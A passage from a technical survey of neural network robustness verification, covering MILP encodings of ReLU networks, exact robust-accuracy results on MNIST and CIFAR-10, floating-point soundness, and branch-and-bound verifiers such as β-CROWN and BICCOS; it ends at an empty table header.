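Mao and colleagues call their negative result a universal convex barrier because the limit that Salman and colleagues measured for single neurons is a special case of it. For any input region, any size of error and any window that covers a fixed fraction of the depth below 100%, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation is wrong by at least that much. The result also holds for other common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. Unlike the NP-completeness results, it does not depend on P ≠ NP, because the verifier has unlimited computing time. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program.

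The theorem is "universal" because it applies to every relaxation, not every network. For each relaxation, there is a network for which its bounds are not exact, and the proof constructs one specifically to show this. Many networks, including some of the examples above, have exact bounds under much weaker relaxations.

The theorem also does not cover relaxations that span the whole network. The tightest relaxation of all layers together is exact by definition, although Mao and colleagues conclude that their result essentially rules out complete verifiers based solely on convex relaxation. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that computing this exact relaxation is no easier than verifying the network. Methods that add linear constraints across all layers are looser versions of it. Semidefinite relaxations, which can keep products between distant layers, also fall outside the theorem's framework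 of linear constraints on neighbouring layers.

The barrier theorem therefore gives no estimate of how loose a relaxation is on a trained network. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, kPoly left 83 of the 1,000 images undecided, and the theorem does not determine how many of them are robust.

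## Exact verification by mixed-integer programming

A tighter relaxation could certify more of the images that kPoly left undecided, but it can never show that an image is vulnerable. A complete verifier can prove either that an image is robust or that it is vulnerable. The most direct way to build one is to encode every ReLU exactly and give the problem to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues made this fast enough to compute the true robust accuracy of several digit classifiers. For those networks, the gap can be divided exactly into robust images that the verifier failed to certify and vulnerable images that the attack missed.

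### One binary variable per unstable unit

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, y its output, and l < 0 < u its intermediate bounds. The encoding adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0, a ∈ {0, 1}.

When a = 0, the unit is inactive: y ≤ u·a and y ≥ 0 force y = 0, y ≥ z allows only inputs z ≤ 0, and y ≤ z − l holds for all of them. When a = 1, the unit is active: y ≤ z and y ≥ z force y = z, y ≥ 0 allows only inputs z ≥ 0, and y ≤ u holds for all of them. Together the two cases allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. A stable unit needs no binary variable because it is linear throughout the box.

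Now let a take any value between 0 and 1. The limit u·a rises with a, and the limit z − l(1 − a) falls, because l is negative. The largest y that satisfies both is where they meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper side of the triangle, and y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are the other two sides. For example, if a unit has l = −1 and u = 3, the two upper bounds on y at z = 0 meet at a = 0.25, where y can be as large as 0.75. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence directly in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, though it was already common knowledge in the field. For given intermediate bounds, the exact problem therefore differs from the triangle linear program only in requiring each a to be a whole number.

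A MILP solver starts from the relaxed program and restores this requirement step by step. The two-ReLU network at T = 2.5 shows how:

| Values fixed so far | Smallest margin in the relaxed program |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5 |
| a₁ = 0 | 0.5 |
| a₁ = 1 | −0.5 |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 | 0.5 |
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | 0.5 |

The solver can drop a case once its relaxed margin is positive. Fixing a₁ = 0 settles that half, but a₁ = 1 needs a second split. The resulting three cases cover every possible input, and each has a minimum margin of 0.5, so the input is robust. At T = 1.9, the same search reaches a real input with a margin of −0.1, such as x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the solver returns it as an adversarial example.

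The search solved five linear programs, called nodes. With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ final cases, so the method depends on settling most of them early.

Strengthening the encoding can settle cases earlier. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, proved that the four constraints are as tight as possible for a ReLU with a single number as input, but not for a ReLU whose input is a weighted sum. For example, if y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, the relaxed encoding allows y = 0.25 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the true output is 0. The inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂ holds for every allowed input and forces y to 0 at that point. Anderson and colleagues derived the complete family of such inequalities with the binary variable included. Adding a few rounds of the most violated ones sped up a commercial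 solver by orders of magnitude on some MNIST verification problems.

### Tight bounds before the search

The intermediate bounds determine which units need a binary variable and appear as coefficients in the encoding. Loose bounds leave more units to split and enlarge the triangle relaxations at every node of the search tree. Tight bounds take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues compute them only where they can change the problem.

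Progressive tightening first bounds each unit's input by interval arithmetic. If these bounds prove that the unit is stable, the method stops there, since tighter bounds would not change the encoding. Otherwise it solves linear programs over all the earlier layers to tighten the bounds. The first hidden layer never needs the linear programs, because its interval bounds are already exact. The method treats the output layer similarly, and drops any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

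The verifier also computes its bounds over the perturbation box around the image, whereas earlier MILP verifiers computed them over all valid images. It keeps l and u separate, while several earlier verifiers replaced both with one number M = max(−l, u) and used the range from −M to M. For the unit with l = −1 and u = 3, the wider range raises the relaxed output at z = 0 from 0.75 to 1.5. A range from −M to M always contains zero, so it cannot by itself show that a unit is stable.

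Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each of these choices by removing one at a time. They used a small convolutional MNIST classifier with certified training, at ε = 0.1.

| Version | Seconds computing bounds | Seconds searching | Total seconds | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
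| Bounds over all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| One number M for both bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

The times are averages per image, and the third row leaves out 3,593 seconds spent once on bounds that every image can reuse. Progressive tightening halves the total time but does not change the search. Using bounds over all valid images makes the verifier 16 times slower, and using a single M makes it about 1,300 times slower. The full verifier spends 98% of its time on bounds, and for most images it then needs no search. Tjeng and colleagues ran these tests in place of a direct comparison with earlier MILP verifiers, whose code was not public.

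### The exact results

Tjeng and colleagues then ran the verifier on five kinds of network, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image on a machine with eight processors:

- one hidden layer of 500 units
- two hidden layers of 200 units each
- a small convolutional network with 4,804 units on MNIST and 6,244 on CIFAR-10
- a large convolutional network with 48,064 units
- a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, with 107,496 units

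Some networks were trained adversarially on PGD examples. The others had certified training, with either Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound (LP) or a semidefinite bound (SDP). The results below are error rates. The MILP columns give the share of images that the MILP verifier showed to be misclassified or vulnerable, and the share that it could not certify. When the two shares are equal, the error rate is exact.

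| Network and training | ε | No attack | PGD | MILP lower | MILP upper | Earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 4.45% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | – |
| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
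| MNIST, one layer of 500, SDP | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 34.77% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, LP | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 41.98% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
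| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, LP | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 53.59% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, LP | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 78.52% |

For five of the eleven rows, the verifier either proved robustness or found an adversarial example for every test image. It also found an adversarial example for every image that PGD had attacked successfully. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours for the adversarially trained network with two layers of 200 units.

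The next table divides the gap between PGD and the earlier verifier, in percentage points. "Open" images are those that reached the time limit.

| Network and training | ε | Gap | Missed attacks | Looseness | Open | Missed share | Looseness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 1.83 | 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 6% | 93% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 0 | 16% | 84% |
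| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 6.38 | 0.71 | 5.67 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, SDP | 0.1 | 23.26 | 2.85 | 7.68 | 12.73 | 12% | 33% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.2 | 7.96 | 1.14 | 6.82 | 0 | 14% | 86% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, LP | 0.3 | 22.28 | 4.42 | 17.79 | 0.07 | 20% | 80% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.3 | 12.33 | 3.09 | 9.24 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
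| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.4 | 23.27 | 9.76 | 13.51 | 0 | 42% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, LP | 2/255 | 5.36 | 1.61 | 3.39 | 0.36 | 30% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, LP | 8/255 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 39% | 46% |

Looseness accounts for more of the gap than vulnerability in every row, but by a smaller margin at larger radii. At ε = 0.4, the true robust accuracy of the small convolutional network is 51.02%. PGD's estimate of 60.78% was 9.76 points too high, and the earlier verifier's bound of 37.51% was 13.51 points too low. The MILP runs of Salman and colleagues showed a similar pattern for certified training, although their verifier, a triangle linear program, was tighter.

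The network with semidefinite training was the hardest to settle. The MILP verifier left 1,645 images open, but the earlier semidefinite verifier had certified 372 of them, so the table counts only 1,273 as open. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a simplified copy of this network. They set the smallest 80% of the hidden layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the output layer's weights to zero, and rescaled the rest. The copy's error on unaltered images was 4.22%, compared with 4.18% for the original, and its exact error was between 15.03% and 18.26%. The copy is a different network, so these bounds may not hold for the original. If the original's exact error is also in that range, at least two thirds of the 1,273 open images are robust.

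The adversarially trained convolutional network has no earlier bound for comparison. Its exact error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%, because the solver reached the time limit on 3% of the test images.

### Which adversarial examples PGD missed

The minimum adversarial distortion of an image is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. The image is robust at radius ε exactly when this distance is larger than ε. In the two-ReLU network, the smallest margin within radius r is T − 2r, so the minimum distortion is T/2, which is 0.95 at T = 1.9 and 1.25 at T = 2.5.

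A MILP solver can compute this distance directly. It minimises a variable e while requiring that no coordinate changes by more than e and that the network mislabels the altered image. On MNIST networks with two or three layers of 20 units and normal training, Tjeng and colleagues did this two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best distance certified by the incomplete verifiers averaged less than half the true one. For larger networks, Salman and colleagues could only bound the distance, from above with PGD and from below with a relaxed verifier.

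Knowing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example also helps identify which images PGD fails on. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by this distance for the four small convolutional networks with LP training, one for each radius from 0.1 to 0.4, and ran PGD from a single random start per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

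If an image's nearest adversarial example is close to the centre of the box, there are probably many more further out, and so large regions of good starting points for PGD. If the nearest one is just inside the edge, the adversarial region may be tiny. Tjeng and colleagues offered this explanation as an intuition, and it fits their measurements. They also pointed out that a network could look robust to PGD if most of its adversarial examples lay just inside ε.

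In the error table for the same four networks, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 11% of the correctly classified images that had one at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

Later attacks are stronger. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports an attack on ReLU networks that does not follow gradients. It gave robust accuracies similar to those from PGD or significantly lower. On the MNIST network mentioned earlier, at ε = 0.3, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.64 points of the certified accuracy. Current attacks would therefore probably miss smaller shares than those in the tables.

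The best direct comparison between attacks and exact distances is in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023). Marro and Lombardi ran seven simple and well-known attacks, including PGD and the Brendel & Bethge attack, on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they compared the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by any attack with the exact distance from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. They tested nine networks per dataset, with normal or adversarial training.

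On average, the distances found by the attacks were 4.09% too long on MNIST and 2.21% too long on CIFAR-10. The error was below 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A configuration of the same attacks that needed less compute did about as well. It took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment with the exact solver took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

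If an attack always overestimates the minimum distortion by 4%, its error affects the measured accuracy at ε = 0.1 only through images whose minimum distortion is between about 0.096 and 0.1. The number of images in that range depends on the network, and certified training for radius ε could put many there.

Marro and Lombardi's networks were small, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the normally trained ones reached only 48% to 56% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They also left out images for which the solver found no optimal answer, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. Attacks may do worst on those images, so the averages could be too favourable to the attacks. The first exact comparisons were even smaller in scale. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used Reluplex to improve on attack results for ten MNIST images, each with nine target labels.

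### Unstable units and solve time

Two networks in the error table have the same architecture, the same radius and very different solve times.

| Network and training | ε | Hidden units | Mean unstable units | Mean classes ruled out | Mean nodes | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 2 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.7 |
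| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, SDP | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 4,641 | 312.4 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, LP | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 41 | 15.2 |

The small convolutional network with LP training has 121 unstable units on average and takes 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the adversarially trained version has 546 and takes 136 seconds. The network with 500 hidden units takes longer to verify than the one with 107,496 hidden units.

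Only unstable units need a binary variable. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that each unstable unit a verifier proves stable halves the worst-case number of cases. The worst case is a poor guide to typical solve times, though. The adversarially trained convolutional network has about 425 more unstable units than its certified counterpart, which multiplies the worst case by 2⁴²⁵, but its average solve time is only 39 times as long.

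Solve time depends on more than the number of unstable units. The residual network has 1,906 unstable units but takes only 15 seconds, because the relaxed program is enough to decide nearly every image. The search used three nodes or fewer on 95% of the images. The 500-unit network and the large convolutional network have similar numbers of unstable units, but the bounds ruled out no classes on the 500-unit network and nearly seven on the convolutional one. Tjeng and colleagues found that solve time tracked both the number of unstable units and the number of classes left to check.

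Both numbers depend on ε. In the small convolutional network with LP training for radius 0.1, the number of unstable units jumps once the test radius passes 0.102. The other two networks Tjeng and colleagues examined this way showed no such jump. A short solve time at the training radius is therefore weak evidence of a short solve time at a larger radius.

Liao and colleagues tested a network trained without regard for verification, with five layers of 100 ReLUs, on MNIST at ε = 0.026. Attacked accuracy was 90%. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, a full MILP encoding certified 40% of images and left half undecided, taking 6,100 seconds per image on average. On a residual CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and certified training, certified and attacked accuracy were both 25%, and verification took two seconds per image. That network classified only 29% of unaltered images correctly.

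On larger networks, branch-and-bound verifiers that run on graphics processors have replaced full MILP encodings. Liao and colleagues still use MILP on the images those verifiers leave undecided. They give binary variables to a few selected ReLUs, relax the others to triangles, and solve many small programs to bound one unit after another. To choose the ReLUs, they solve one linear program and use its solution to estimate how much making each ReLU exact would improve the bound. They prove that the estimate is never too low, so a ReLU with a low estimate can stay relaxed with little loss. Their selection rule needed about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier one for the same accuracy.

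They tested the combination on six hard-to-verify networks, the largest with about 16,600 ReLUs and 2 million parameters. A leading branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 2,000 seconds had left 20% to 58% of images undecided. Running it briefly and then passing the hard images to the small MILPs left 8% to 15% undecided, at an average of 46 to 417 seconds per image.

Even the choice of solver changes how many images remain unresolved. On the small convolutional network with LP training at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues got an exact error of 4.38% with the commercial solver Gurobi. Under the same time limit, the free solver Cbc bounded the error between 4.30% and 4.82%, and GLPK, also free, bounded it between 3.50% and 7.30%. PGD would have given a better lower bound than GLPK did.

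### Exact in real arithmetic

The encoding describes a network that computes with real numbers. Computers round after almost every operation, which affects both the solver and the network.

A MILP solver uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts solutions that violate constraints by up to a small tolerance. If the smallest margin is very close to zero, the solver may report that an image is robust even though an adversarial example exists. Running the network once can confirm an adversarial example, but the solver's certificate can't be checked this way.

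Deployed networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order of additions in a large network can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still be wrong about the deployed one. They tested several leading verifiers, including the one by Tjeng and colleagues, on networks designed to expose this difference, and every verifier failed on at least some of them. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still be about the real-number network. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural-network computations on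 different hardware, also notes that proofs about real numbers can certify networks that fail in floating point.

Szász and colleagues used networks built to mislead a verifier, so their results do not measure how often ordinary networks are affected. Rounding errors are normally tiny and can change a label only where the margin is nearly zero, so accounting for them would probably hardly change the percentages in the tables above. But a proof that is almost always right gives a weaker guarantee than "exact" suggests, particularly if the network comes from someone with a reason to mislead the verifier.

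The chain of inequalities between certified, true and attacked accuracy also assumes that all three refer to the same function. An attack can make the deployed network misclassify a perturbed image even though a verifier correctly certified the original image for the real-number version of the network, so attacked accuracy could in principle fall below certified accuracy.

Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the deployment. If the order of operations and the rounding rules are fixed and known, bound propagation in the same order is sound. Another approach analyses the program that runs the network instead of an idealised model. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), existing tools of this kind scale poorly to large networks, so people either return to real-number models or test the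 network without proving anything.

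## Branch and bound on adversarially trained networks

A MILP solver solves a linear program for every case it examines, and on adversarially trained convolutional networks it often reaches the time limit before it finishes. Newer verifiers use the same kind of case-by-case search, branch and bound, but they bound the cases by back-substitution on graphics processors. On several benchmark networks they have closed most of the gap between certified and attacked accuracy. The networks' weights stayed the same, so the entire increase in certified accuracy came from reducing verifier looseness.

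### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

For one image and one rival class, the search runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, stop, because the margin is positive everywhere.
2. Choose an unstable unit and split the box into the inputs that make the unit's input z at least 0 and those that make it at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a triangle.
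3. Bound each case separately and drop it if its bound is positive.
4. Split the remaining cases on further units until no case remains, a case yields an adversarial example, or the time runs out.

Given enough time, branch and bound always finishes, because the number of unstable units is finite and the network is linear once the search has split them all. The limit that Salman and colleagues measured does not apply here because it is for a single relaxation of the whole box. Branch and bound computes a new relaxation for each case, with fewer triangles after each split.

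On the two-ReLU network at T = 2.5, the search visits the same cases as the MILP solver but doesn't need a linear program. The upper line for an unsplit unit is still z/2 + 1.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

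As before, splitting on z₁ certifies only the inactive half, and a second split on z₂ finishes the proof with three final cases.

The search can also stop early and still be sound. The open and finished cases together cover the whole box, so the smallest of their bounds is a valid lower bound on the margin. After the first split above, the bounds are 0.5 and −0.5, so the bound for the whole box is still −0.5. Half the box is proven safe, but the overall bound rises only when the search improves the case with the lowest bound. If the search runs out of time, the image stays undecided. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, stop their complete verifier early to use it as a strong incomplete one.

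### Split constraints without linear programs

A split makes one ReLU linear and also restricts the inputs. A linear program can easily include this restriction as a constraint, but ordinary back-substitution ignores it because its last step minimises over the entire input box.

Branch and bound with plain CROWN is not complete, because back-substitution does not enforce the split constraints. For example, the margin 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.1 equals |x| + 0.1, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0.1. In the active case, x ≥ 0, the margin is x + 0.1, but back-substitution still allows x = −1 and returns −0.9. The inactive case also gives −0.9, at x = 1. No unit remains to split, so the verifier cannot certify the margin. A lower slope of ½ would have certified it before any split, but the slope has no effect once the ReLU is linear. Earlier verifiers used linear programs to settle such cases.

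Wang and colleagues bring the restriction back with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split, in a method they named β-CROWN. For a case with z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from the margin. Since βz is never negative in that case, the result is never above the true margin, and any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the margin. For z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. In the example, the active case becomes

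x + 0.1 − βx = 0.1 + (1 − β)x,

whose minimum over the whole box is 0.1 − |1 − β|. Setting β = 1 gives 0.1, the exact answer.

In a deeper network, the extra term changes the split unit's coefficient when back-substitution reaches that unit's layer, and the substitution then continues down to the input as usual. For fixed multipliers, computation grows with network size as it does for CROWN. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers with a few gradient steps and stop at any point, as α-CROWN does with the slopes.

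Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN with the best slopes and multipliers gives exactly the value of the triangle linear program with the split constraints. β-CROWN can also adjust the intermediate bounds for each subproblem, which a linear program with precomputed bounds cannot do. To limit the number of parameters, all units in a layer share one set of slopes and multipliers for their intermediate bounds.

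Multipliers also detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose two units receive x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5, and the search assumes that both are active. No x satisfies both conditions. Subtracting β times each input from the margin gives

margin − β(x − 0.5) − β(−x − 0.5) = margin + β,

which grows without limit as β grows. The bound eventually becomes positive and the verifier drops the empty case.

Wang and colleagues measured the speed on a standard set of 300 problems, 100 for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Each problem has one image, one rival class and its own radius, and the time limit was one hour. On the network called Base, an older verifier that solved a linear program for every case examined about 1,020 cases per problem in 2,368 seconds. β-CROWN, with the same rule for choosing units, examined about 510,000 in 226 seconds. The rates were roughly 0.4 and 2,250 cases per second, although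 the older results come from different hardware. The older verifier timed out on 36% of problems and β-CROWN on 6%.

### Choosing the next unit

The choice of unit matters because a good split can settle both subproblems at once, while a poor one can leave two that are as hard as the original. BaBSR, the rule in the comparison above, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable unit would raise the bound and picks the unit with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds after splitting each one, and picks the one that improves the bound most.

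On the Base network, switching β-CROWN from BaBSR to FSB cut the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds. The share of problems that ran out of time fell from 6% to 3%. On the Deep network, the number of cases fell from 205 to 41, but the time only fell from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. That network was already easy to verify, and the extra calculations for each choice took up most of the time saved. Researchers have also trained graph neural networks to choose which unit to split.

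### Tighter bounds for every case

A tighter relaxation leaves branch and bound with fewer cases to examine, but each case takes longer. MN-BaB tightens the relaxation by adding PRIMA's joint constraints. On the four networks discussed below that MN-BaB could handle, it certified fewer images than β-CROWN, even though its time limit was 600 seconds per image and β-CROWN's was 200.

PRIMA's constraints relate a few units within one layer. General-purpose MILP solvers add cutting planes that can involve variables from any layer, including the 0-or-1 variables that record whether a ReLU is active. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that such solvers quickly solved, sometimes without any branching, some problems on which the best verifiers ran out of time. So they extended β-CROWN to accept arbitrary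 linear constraints and named the result GCP-CROWN.

Each cutting plane gets its own multiplier. In the two-ReLU network, the joint constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 holds for every real input, so y₁ + y₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 − 1 is never positive. Adding it to the margin, with a multiplier of 1, can therefore only lower the margin:

2.5 − y₁ − y₂ + (y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − 1) = 1.5 − x₁.

The two unknown outputs cancel, and the minimum is 0.5 without a single split.

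GCP-CROWN obtains its cuts from a commercial MILP solver with branching switched off. The solver runs on CPUs while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the search adds new cuts as they arrive. If none arrive, the method is the same as β-CROWN. All the cuts are derived from the unsplit problem, so they hold in every subproblem. The search handles the easiest subproblems first, because the cuts improve with time and the hard subproblems need the strongest ones.

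On the Base network, GCP-CROWN reduced the average number of cases per problem from 208,000 to about 2,600, and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. It was the first verifier to settle all 300 problems within the hour. But on larger networks, the MILP solver may not produce any cuts before the time limit.

### Cuts from solved cases

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take cuts from the search itself, which removes the need for a MILP solver. Their method is called BICCOS. Suppose the search has certified the case in which units 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any adversarial example must then lie elsewhere, so at least one of the two units must be active there. In terms of the binary variables a₁ and a₃ from the MILP encoding, this means

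a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

The general cut follows the same idea. If a solved case has the units in a set P active and the units in a set N inactive, then

Σ aᵢ (over P) − Σ aᵢ (over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of units in P. Only the solved pattern makes the left side equal to |P|, so the cut excludes that pattern and no other.

Unlike the cuts in GCP-CROWN, these cuts can exclude real behaviour of the network. Some real inputs may leave both units inactive, but the verifier has already proven that the margin is positive at all of them. The cut is therefore sound for deciding whether an adversarial example exists, but a bound computed with it may be higher than the true minimum margin over the whole box.

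The cuts add no information when used naively. In the two-ReLU network, the search certifies the case where unit 1 is inactive and obtains the cut a₁ = 1, but the only remaining case already assumes that unit 1 is active. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same redundancy occurs throughout an ordinary search tree, and they make the cuts useful in two ways.

BICCOS can strengthen cuts by shortening them. A solved case may have reached a positive bound after six splits when three of them would have been enough. BICCOS ranks the splits by how much each raised the bound. Among those without a positive multiplier, it drops some of the lowest-ranked and recomputes the bound. If the bound is still positive, the shorter list gives a stronger cut, and BICCOS tries to shorten it further. It can also merge cuts. For example, "units 1 and 2 are not both active" and "unit 1 is active only if unit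 2 is" together imply that unit 1 is inactive.

BICCOS also grows several search trees for a short time, each with different first splits, and lets them share cuts. Suppose one tree for the two-ReLU network splits on z₁ first and another on z₂. The first certifies the case where unit 1 is inactive, which gives the cut a₁ = 1, and the second gives a₂ = 1 in the same way. With both cuts, only the case where both units are active remains, and its margin is at least 0.5. Sharing cuts saves no work in such a small example, but in a large network one cut can remove parts of many branches. After this phase, BICCOS keeps the tree it has expanded most.

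The order in which the verifier works through the cases also matters. If an image is robust and its cases share no information, the verifier has to settle all of them, so the order makes no difference. Order does matter for BICCOS, which starts with the cases that have the fewest splits because they yield the shortest cuts. For vulnerable images, the search can stop at the first adversarial example, so a different order is best. Oliva, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), starts with the cases most likely to contain an adversarial example, judged by their depth in the tree and how negative their bound is. On 690 problems for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was up to 25 times faster than earlier methods on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gains came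 mainly from vulnerable inputs, so this ordering should do more to find adversarial examples that attacks missed than to raise certified accuracy.

### The gap on networks that joint relaxations left open

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the networks from the earlier comparison of joint relaxations, using the same radii and 1,000 test images. The figures below are percentages of those images, and the last column is the upper bound minus the β-CROWN figure.

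| Network and training | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper bound | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six layers, normal | 57.4 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 12.7 |
| MNIST, nine layers, normal | 50.6 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 | 17.6 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, normal | 34.7 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 73.6 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial | 39.9 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 1.8 |
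| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, adversarial | 45.9 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 24.5 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0 |

On the small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, kPoly left 82 images undecided. The earlier comparison gave 83 because it used an upper bound of 48.2% instead of the 48.1% used here. β-CROWN certified 64 more images than kPoly, so at least 64 of the 82 are robust and 18 remain undecided. β-CROWN took about 7 seconds per image, while kPoly took 86 seconds on a different machine.

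A network's size is a poor guide to the gap between its attacked and certified accuracy. The large convolutional CIFAR-10 network has 62,464 units and a gap of 3.4 points. The nine-layer MNIST network has only 1,610 units (eight hidden layers of 200 and ten outputs) but a gap of 17.6 points, even though Wang and colleagues spent most of its time budget tightening the intermediate bounds with a MILP solver.

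### The SDP-FO benchmark

Researchers most often compare branch-and-bound verifiers on seven networks, most of them adversarially trained. The networks come from tests of SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier that needed two to three hours on a graphics processor for each image and rival class. The perturbation radius is 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the six CIFAR-10 networks. The names in the table are the benchmark's labels.

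All figures except those for SDP-FO are based on 200 test images per network. Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN alongside BICCOS with a limit of 200 seconds per image, so these three columns are comparable. SDP-FO ran for more than 20 hours per image. The CROWN column comes from Wang and colleagues. The upper bound comes from a PGD attack. The last column gives the share of the gap between CROWN and PGD that BICCOS closed.

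| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | PGD bound | Images still open | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
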